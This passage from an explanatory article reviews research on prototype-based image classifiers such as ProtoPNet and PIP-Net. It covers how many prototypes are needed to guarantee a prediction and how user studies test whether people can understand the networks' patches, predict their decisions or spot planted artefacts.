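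The figure for ProtoPNet also varies a lot between trained networks. The 2025 paper reports an average of 239 prototypes on CUB for a network with 84% accuracy. *Towards Abductive Latent Explanations*, an earlier workshop paper by Soria, Chihani and colleagues, reports 427 for one with 68% accuracy and says the ten most active prototypes were never enough. The figure varies even more between tasks. On Stanford Cars, a ProtoPNet needed 25 prototypes on average, and only 12 when its prediction was correct. On handwritten digits, one needed 9.

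In the 2025 paper, wrong predictions took more prototypes on average than correct ones, with 352 against 217 on the CUB bird dataset and 141 against 12 on Stanford Cars. Soria and colleagues suggest that a large set could warn users that a prediction is uncertain. It probably could, but a guarantee would also be harder to reach when the top class has only a narrow lead over the second, and that lead is much quicker to compute.

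The distance-based methods work well when the grid is small. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures, the network's grid had a single cell, and the triangle inequality reduced the average number needed from 41 prototypes to 9 pairs. On CUB, the 2025 ProtoPNet needed 671 pairs for correct predictions and all 98,000 for wrong ones.

These methods are also slow on CUB. In the 2026 tests on ProtoPNet, the triangle inequality method took three and a half minutes per photograph on average and the intersecting spheres method took 41 minutes. Neither finished within the time limit for TesNet or the Gaussian network.

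### Why sparse, non-negative weights help

PIP-Net's weights are never negative, so an unreported prototype can't lower the score of the predicted class. The reported prototypes therefore set a minimum for that score. In ProtoPNet, an unreported prototype may have a small negative weight for the predicted class and a positive one for a rival, so it can both lower the predicted class's score and raise the rival's.

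Most of PIP-Net's weights are also exactly zero, so reporting the few prototypes with a nonzero weight for the predicted class completely determines that class's score, and only a few others can raise the score of any given rival. Soria and colleagues built a separate method on this, which starts by reporting the predicted class's own prototypes. It treats every unreported activation as if it could be as high as 1, the maximum in PIP-Net, and keeps reporting the prototype that most lowers the strongest rival's possible score until no rival could win.

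Suppose the predicted class scores 12, and a rival class has three prototypes with weights of 8, 6 and 2, so it could score as high as 16. If the method reports that the rival's first prototype has an activation of only 0.1, the rival can score at most 0.8 + 6 + 2 = 8.8, which is too low to change the prediction.

PIP-Net's low figure on CUB probably comes from its activations as well as its sparse weights. Ranking by activation works best if activations fall quickly towards zero, and PIP-Net's do because its prototypes compete for each patch. In ProtoPNet, even a poor match scores about half a point. Suppose the reported prototypes give the predicted species 12 points, and a rival has ten unreported prototypes with a weight of 1. The lowest reported activation has to fall below 1.2 before the rival is ruled out. The list must include every prototype, of any species, that scores higher than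 that, and there may be hundreds for a photograph of a sparrow.

PIP-Net's advantage is less clear on the other two datasets in the 2026 paper, which contain photographs of 102 kinds of flower and 37 breeds of cat and dog. The table shows the average number of prototypes needed. The paper's percentages imply the figures marked "about":

| Network and method | CUB | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
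| ProtoPNet, by activation | 314 | 199 | 99 |
| PIP-Net, by activation | 18 | 135 | 131 |
| PIP-Net, by weight | about 216 | 103 | 30 |
| TesNet, by activation | 58 | 295 | about 16 |
| Gaussian, by activation | 95 | 257 | 63 |

Soria and colleagues write that PIP-Net has the smallest explanations on all three datasets, but TesNet needed fewer prototypes on pets. The method based on weights does badly on CUB, probably because it must rule out 199 other classes and assume the worst case for each of their unreported prototypes. The method took less than a tenth of a second on flowers and pets and about one second on CUB.

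Non-negative weights help most when there are few classes. The gazelle classifier of Boneh Shitrit and colleagues also has non-negative weights, and it adds no constant to its scores, so each score is exactly the sum of its prototypes' contributions. With 96 prototypes and two sexes, a user could look at every contribution to both scores, and so wouldn't need a guarantee that a subset is enough to fix the prediction.

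### A network that uses one prototype per class

Another way to shorten the list is to base each class score on fewer prototypes. In *ProtoSolo*, Peng, He and Chen (2025) describe a network with ten prototypes per class in which only the most active one contributes to the class score. The network compares each prototype with a whole channel of the feature grid, a 7 by 7 map, rather than with a single patch embedding.

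ProtoSolo scored 74.9% on CUB, compared with 79.2% for ProtoPNet. On Stanford Cars it scored 89.5%, the highest of the ten networks tested. Its lower score on birds comes mainly from relying on one prototype, since ProtoPNet scored 72.4% with the same restriction.

Peng and colleagues report that explaining a class takes 1 prototype in ProtoSolo, 10 in ProtoPNet and 12 in PIP-Net. These figures count the prototypes that contribute to a class's score, not the number needed to guarantee the prediction. In their example, a Laysan albatross prototype has an activation of 4.99 and contributes 15.89 points, so its weight is about 3.2. The best western gull prototype has an activation of 1.92 and contributes 5.11 points, for a weight of about 2.7.

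If all classes had the same weight, the most active prototype would always belong to the predicted class, and reporting it would be enough. With unequal weights, a class with a weight of 4 could beat the albatross with any activation above 3.97, so the explanation would have to list prototypes from most to least active until the activations fell below that value. The list would often be short, and ProtoSolo's predictions are probably much easier to guarantee than ProtoPNet's, but Peng and colleagues didn't test this.

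### How much the guarantee is worth

Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of ProtoPNet's usual explanations are misleading, and they add in the workshop paper that some images match an explanation but are assigned to a different class. Their method doesn't quite show that such images exist. When a set fails the test, some combination of activations within the allowed range would change the prediction, but there may be no image that produces it. For bird A, the worst case after one report is a penguin with a perfect royal beak, an equally clear emperor beak and an emperor's neck patch. On CIFAR-10, taking distances into account made the lists much shorter, which suggests that such impossible combinations are responsible for part of their length.

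The numbers are therefore upper limits on how many prototypes a guarantee needs, but they are still large enough to be a problem for ProtoPNet. Soria and colleagues admit that it would be dishonest to call an explanation with hundreds of prototypes interpretable. They attribute the long lists to the networks, whose embeddings don't separate the classes cleanly. This is partly fair, but tighter bounds would also shorten the lists.

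Most users don't need to rule out every possible image. For example, someone who wonders why a bird isn't a Brewer's sparrow needs a comparison with that species and has little use for a proof that also covers seabirds.

A weaker test is to remove everything except the reported features from one image and check whether the prediction stays the same. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) do this for ordinary classifiers in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*. They describe an image's embedding with up to 300 named concepts from CLIP, then erase all but a few. The remaining concepts are sufficient if the classifier still predicts the original class.

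Their test assumes that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original class. This lets them run a single check instead of checking every combination of the other concepts. They report evidence that the assumption holds in their models.

Small sets of concepts often pass this test. Sets of one or two concepts applied to more images than longer sets did. For each of the four groups of images examined, there was at least one method of erasing with which five or fewer sets covered every image. "Harbour" alone was sufficient for some pictures of ships, and "forest" for some pictures of deer. These results could help find shortcuts, although Canizales and colleagues note that some odd concepts may come from the translation between CLIP and the classifier.

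An image can also have many sufficient sets. For correctly classified cars, one combination of methods found an average of 548 per image, so a user who sees one shouldn't assume it is the only reason for the prediction.

The weaker test is too easy for a prototype network to pass. If the royal's beak is the only prototype left for bird A, "royal" scores 80 and "emperor" scores 0. Nearly any prototype belonging to the predicted class would give the same result, however little it mattered. A better compromise might be to collect real photographs with nearly the same values for the reported prototypes and count how many get the same prediction. This would give a probability rather than a proof, but it would exclude combinations of features that no real penguin could have.

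Even a perfect guarantee covers only the prototype activations, not the image features that cause them. The workshop paper explicitly assumes that the backbone represents the image properly, and the guarantee doesn't test this. If the prototype that users take for a royal's beak actually responded to snow behind the bird, the two reported activations would still guarantee the prediction "royal". The same kind of proof would be possible for the bird classifier whose prototypes are car parts, where the activations of headlight prototypes could guarantee the prediction "auklet".

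## What people can judge and predict from the patches

A set of patches that guarantees a prediction is of little use to someone who can't tell what the patches mean. To find out whether people understand the patches, some studies measure whether they like an explanation, and others measure whether they agree with its matches, such as a pairing of two birds' heads. The most demanding studies test whether people can use the explanation to predict what the model will do or to notice that the model is wrong.

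A good result on one of these measures is little evidence of a good result on the others. A birdwatcher may find an explanation appealing and agree that the two heads look alike, but still be unable to tell which species the network will predict. In ProDG's user study, for example, participants ranked three methods by how well each reflected the model's decision, but they could only report their impressions.

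### Judging one prediction and choosing among four

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested ProtoPNet and ProtoTree on people, along with two heatmap methods, Grad-CAM and BagNet. They recruited 950 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and ran 19 studies with 50 people each. Most participants knew no more than the basics of machine learning.

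In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes of the same picture and chose the one they thought was right, so guessing would give 25%. Kim and colleagues used bird species and hid the species names, so participants had to rely on the explanations.

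They also simplified the explanations. For ProtoPNet, they showed the prototypes beside the matching regions and left out most technical details. ProtoTree's tree had 511 decision nodes, so they showed participants the network's decisions up to the last two nodes. Participants made those last two decisions themselves by judging whether each prototype was present.

The table shows the results on CUB in per cent. The last column covers only photographs that the model classified correctly:

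| Method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Right choice among four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 |

With every method, participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations make people trust even wrong predictions. The explanations did little to prevent misplaced trust, but it is harder to tell how much of it they caused, because no group judged the predictions without explanations, and people who tend to say yes would produce similar figures. Such a group would have had no basis for judging, since the species names were hidden. ProtoPNet's explanations carried some information, since participants believed its correct predictions about 20 percentage points more often than its wrong ones.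 For ProtoTree the difference was only 3 points.

In the distinction task, participants' accuracy was more than double the chance level with ProtoPNet's patches and higher still with Grad-CAM's heatmaps. Participants did poorly with ProtoTree, at about 34%. If they did equally well at both nodes, they judged only about 58% of the single matches as the network did (0.58² ≈ 0.34). They scored 86.5% on practice questions about a simple decision tree, so the tree itself wasn't the obstacle.

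When a model classifies a photograph correctly, predicting its choice and finding the right answer are the same task. Kim and colleagues measured the two separately only for the heatmap methods. When the model explained by Grad-CAM was wrong, participants identified its choice 53.6% of the time but the correct species only 26.4% of the time. The study therefore doesn't show whether patches help people find the right answer when ProtoPNet or ProtoTree is wrong.

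Participants also rated how similar each prototype was to its matching region. Their ratings had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's similarity scores (0.06). The rank correlations for ProtoPNet were negative (−0.25 and −0.52), though neither differed significantly from zero.

People still liked having explanations. On average, they wanted a model to be 6.2 points more accurate before they would give up explanations for identifying birds, a low-risk use, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk use such as self-driving cars. After the task, they rated their own understanding at 3.8, where 4 means "good", and lowered the rating to 3.5 once they saw their scores.

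### Why a match between two heads looks right

Patches can invite confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes, because they show which regions a network matched but not why. Suppose a network matches a bird's head in a new photograph to one in a training photograph. The match might be based on the colour of the crowns, the shape of the beaks, or the same traces of JPEG compression in both files, and the user would see the same two patches in each case. A user who expects a bird classifier to compare heads is likely to agree with the match even if it was based on the compression.

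*LucidPPN* tests how much networks rely on colour by changing the hues in CUB photographs while keeping their brightness. PIP-Net's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 53.0%, so it depended heavily on colour, which people could not have told from a patch of a head. LucidPPN, which displays colour separately from shape and texture, fell from 81.9% to 71.7%. Its greyscale branch alone stayed at 80.3% because it receives no colour.

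In the accompanying user study, 60 people, 30 per network, saw explanations for the two most probable species and guessed which one the network had chosen. They were right 67.9% of the time with LucidPPN and 60.0% with PIP-Net, compared with 50% for random guessing. The difference is only just significant (p = 0.044), and it may be partly due to LucidPPN's display, which linked each prototype to a body part on a drawing of a bird.

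Elhadri and colleagues link this bias to large patches. In their example, a ProtoPNet classifies neighbourhoods as cheaper or more expensive. Someone who believes that trees are a sign of wealth could easily notice a tree in one of its patches and assume that the tree is the reason for the model's classification.

### Rating prototypes, matches and decisions separately

In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) criticise HIVE for relying on fine-grained ratings, which different people use differently. They also object that HIVE hid the activations and used rectangles that can cover more than the network responded to. In their own study, people mostly compared two images or two pairs of images, with an outline around the area where the activation exceeded 70%.

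They tested six prototype networks on CUB, Stanford Cars and seven groups of cats, dogs and their relatives from ImageNet. Two of the networks are variants of ProtoPNet: Deformable ProtoPNet, whose prototypes have pieces that can shift position, and SPARROW, which adds loss terms to make prototypes more coherent. The table shows the percentage of prototypes that people accepted, the percentage of matches they found similar, and how often they correctly guessed the network's decision:

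| Network | Prototype accepted | Match looks similar | Decision guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 | – |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 | 89.9 |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 | 85.4 |

People accepted most of the prototypes but fewer than half of the matches. This agrees with HIVE's finding that people and networks judge similarity differently, and the finding is more convincing because the two studies used different methods. ProtoTree shows why looking at a single patch isn't enough. People accepted nine in ten of its prototypes, although it had the lowest score for consistently finding the same body part in different photographs.

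Participants judged each prototype by imagining someone pointing at the marked region and saying that the picture shows a bird because of that part. A head passes this test regardless of what the network compares, and a watermark fails even if the network relies on it. The first column therefore measures plausibility, and a network whose patches show the artefacts it relies on would score worse than one whose patches don't.

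The high scores for guessing decisions show that people can follow the scoring, but not that they understand the features. Participants saw the ten most active prototypes, each with its class number and a confidence relative to the strongest match, so they could add up the confidences for each class without looking at the patches. That probably explains much of the gap between 96.0% for ProtoPNet here and 54.5% in HIVE, which hid these numbers. ProtoPool did badly because its prototypes belong to several classes, so each one came with three class numbers.

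Davoodi and colleagues also used only pictures for which the ten most active prototypes were enough to reproduce the network's decision. For ProtoPool on CUB, ten prototypes were enough for only 12% of decisions, and 100 of its 202 prototypes were enough for only 39%. ProtoPool's 48.8% therefore comes from a small and unusually simple subset of its decisions.

During preparation for the study, TesNet still reached about 88% accuracy with a single prototype for each of the seven animal groups, but its prototypes looked very little like the regions they matched. A picture only has to be closer to the right prototype than to the other six, so the network can classify well even when a person would not call the prototype and the region similar.

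### Predicting where the model finds a part

In a survey of 120 people, Pardyl and colleagues asked both for ratings and for predictions. They compared DisParQ with PIP-Net and with CFM, which learns a dictionary of concepts from a model trained on pictures and text. Each person answered 42 questions without knowing which method a prototype came from:

- In 21 questions, they saw the patches for one prototype and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly these all showed the same feature.
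- In the other 21, they saw a prototype's patches beside a new picture with four marked regions, and chose the region where the model finds that prototype. They could also answer "none of the above".

DisParQ's prototypes got the highest ratings overall. On CUB they were clearly ahead of both other methods, and on Stanford Cars they were significantly ahead only of CFM. On PartImageNet, which contains many kinds of object, people gave all three methods similarly low ratings. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to the questions about regions:

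| Method | All | CUB | Cars | PartImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisParQ | 69 | 65 | 73 | 69 |
| PIP-Net | 60 | 64 | 64 | 53 |
| CFM | 52 | 50 | 57 | 49 |

Guessing would be right at most 25% of the time, so people could predict all three methods to some extent. Their ratings and predictions gave different rankings. On CUB, people rated DisParQ's prototypes as more consistent than PIP-Net's but predicted both about equally well. On PartImageNet, they saw no difference in consistency but located DisParQ's prototypes 16 percentage points more often. Ratings alone would have wrongly suggested that DisParQ was strongest on CUB.

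The survey had many participants, but its three versions together included only seven prototypes per method for each dataset. The significance tests account for chance variation among participants but not among prototypes. The overall lead over PIP-Net is fairly convincing, but the results for single datasets could change if different prototypes were selected.

Finding the right region is also easier than knowing what the network uses there. A person who sees ten patches showing heads will point to the head in a new picture, regardless of which feature the prototype responds to.

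### Letting people split a prototype

People may also be able to improve the patches. *Personalized Interpretability* presents YoursProtoP, which lets users divide a PIP-Net prototype that mixes two things, such as a bird's head and its wing:

1. An algorithm looks for prototypes whose patches form separate groups in the embedding space, and selects the ten with the least similar groups.
2. The user decides whether each of these is inconsistent. If so, the user labels its patches as concept A, concept B or something else.
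3. The network copies the prototype, together with its weights for the classes.
4. Training adjusts only the original and the copy, so that one responds to A and the other to B.

For a patch of concept A, the loss is $-\log p_A$, where $p_A$ is the activation of the prototype for A, and likewise for B. PIP-Net's prototypes compete for each patch, so raising one lowers the other. Patches that belong to neither concept add a penalty for each of the two activations, proportional to

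$$\ell(p) = \max\big(0,\ -\log(1-p) - 0.1\big)$$

This is zero once the activation is below about 0.1. Afterwards, the network relearns the class weights of the two prototypes.

Fifty-four people tried this, 18 for each dataset:

| | CUB | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes judged inconsistent (%) | 91.7 | 86.1 | 70.6 |
| Judged more consistent after the split (%) | 88.3 | 84.2 | 80.4 |
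| Agreement between users on the labels (%) | 89 | 87 | 50 |
| Average time (minutes) | 6 | 10 | 8 |

The first row covers only the ten bird prototypes that the algorithm had picked out as the worst, so it doesn't mean that nine in ten of PIP-Net's prototypes for birds are inconsistent. The second row probably overstates how well the method works, since people were judging the result of their own work and had no other split to compare it with. The low agreement on pets may mean that those prototypes mixed more than two concepts.

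Part purity, a measure that doesn't depend on opinion, rose from 0.84 to 0.90 for the split prototypes on CUB when the algorithm chose the labels itself. Accuracy on CUB stayed at 84.3%, but on FunnyBirds it fell as the number of splits grew.

Splitting a prototype that responds to both a head and a signature could help with artefacts, because the signature would get its own prototype. The study didn't test this. Splitting can't help if a prototype responds to the signature but all its patches look like heads, because the user would have nothing to separate.

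### Whether people find artefacts

Almost all of these studies test people's understanding of how models recognise ordinary things. HIVE used birds and everyday objects, and Davoodi and colleagues used birds, cars, cats and dogs. The survey on DisParQ and the study of splitting used similar subjects, while LucidPPN's study used only birds. None of them planted an artefact or asked participants to look for one.

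*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* describes a study in which researchers put a coloured square on every training photograph of 100 bird species, with a different colour for each species, and trained a ProtoPNet. They then asked 31 people recruited online to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square.

The software behind this, Proto-RSet, keeps the backbone and the prototypes fixed and changes only the weights $w$ of the last layer. Near the best weights $w^*$, the loss is approximately

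$$L(w) \approx L(w^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w - w^*)^{\top} H\, (w - w^*)$$

where the matrix $H$ describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. All the weights that keep the loss below a chosen limit form an ellipsoid. When a user removes a prototype, Proto-RSet looks for weights inside the ellipsoid that are zero for that prototype. If there are none, it reports that the network can't do without the prototype.

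On average, participants removed 81 prototypes in 34 minutes, including about 2 minutes of computation. Accuracy fell by 0.5 points, compared with 6.4 points when the researchers simply deleted the same prototypes. ProtoPDebug took about 94 minutes of computation to make the same removals, and its effects on accuracy were much less predictable.

So people without training can find artefacts in patches if the artefact is a bright square and someone tells them what to look for. But they didn't all find the same ones. Everyone had the same network and instructions, yet the number of prototypes removed had a standard deviation of 45. The published comparison measures accuracy and time, but not whether the final network still reacted to the squares. It may well have done, because Proto-RSet gives other prototypes more weight when one is removed. In one of the paper's examples, another prototype's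 weight roughly doubled. The same kind of adjustment brought the shortcut back in the stop-sign network.

Proto-RSet's warnings could also mislead users. The researchers used it on a skin-lesion classifier with 21 prototypes and removed nine that looked redundant or lay outside the lesion. Proto-RSet blocked the removal of a tenth suspicious prototype, and when they forced it, accuracy dropped from 70.4% to 57.9%. They count this as protection against an unreasonable request. But a prototype for an artefact that strongly predicts the class would trigger the same warning, because removing it would also raise the loss on the training data.

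The online volunteers who judged bird patches for ProtoPDebug also had a hint, because they were asked whether each patch showed the bird or only background. In the medical audits, researchers looked for the artefacts, in one case with a surgeon's help. Elhadri and colleagues note that tests with experts on real tasks are rare because they are so expensive. A cheaper test would give some people a network that uses a shortcut and others a network that doesn't. Without mentioning artefacts, it would ask both groups whether they would trust the network on photographs from a new source.
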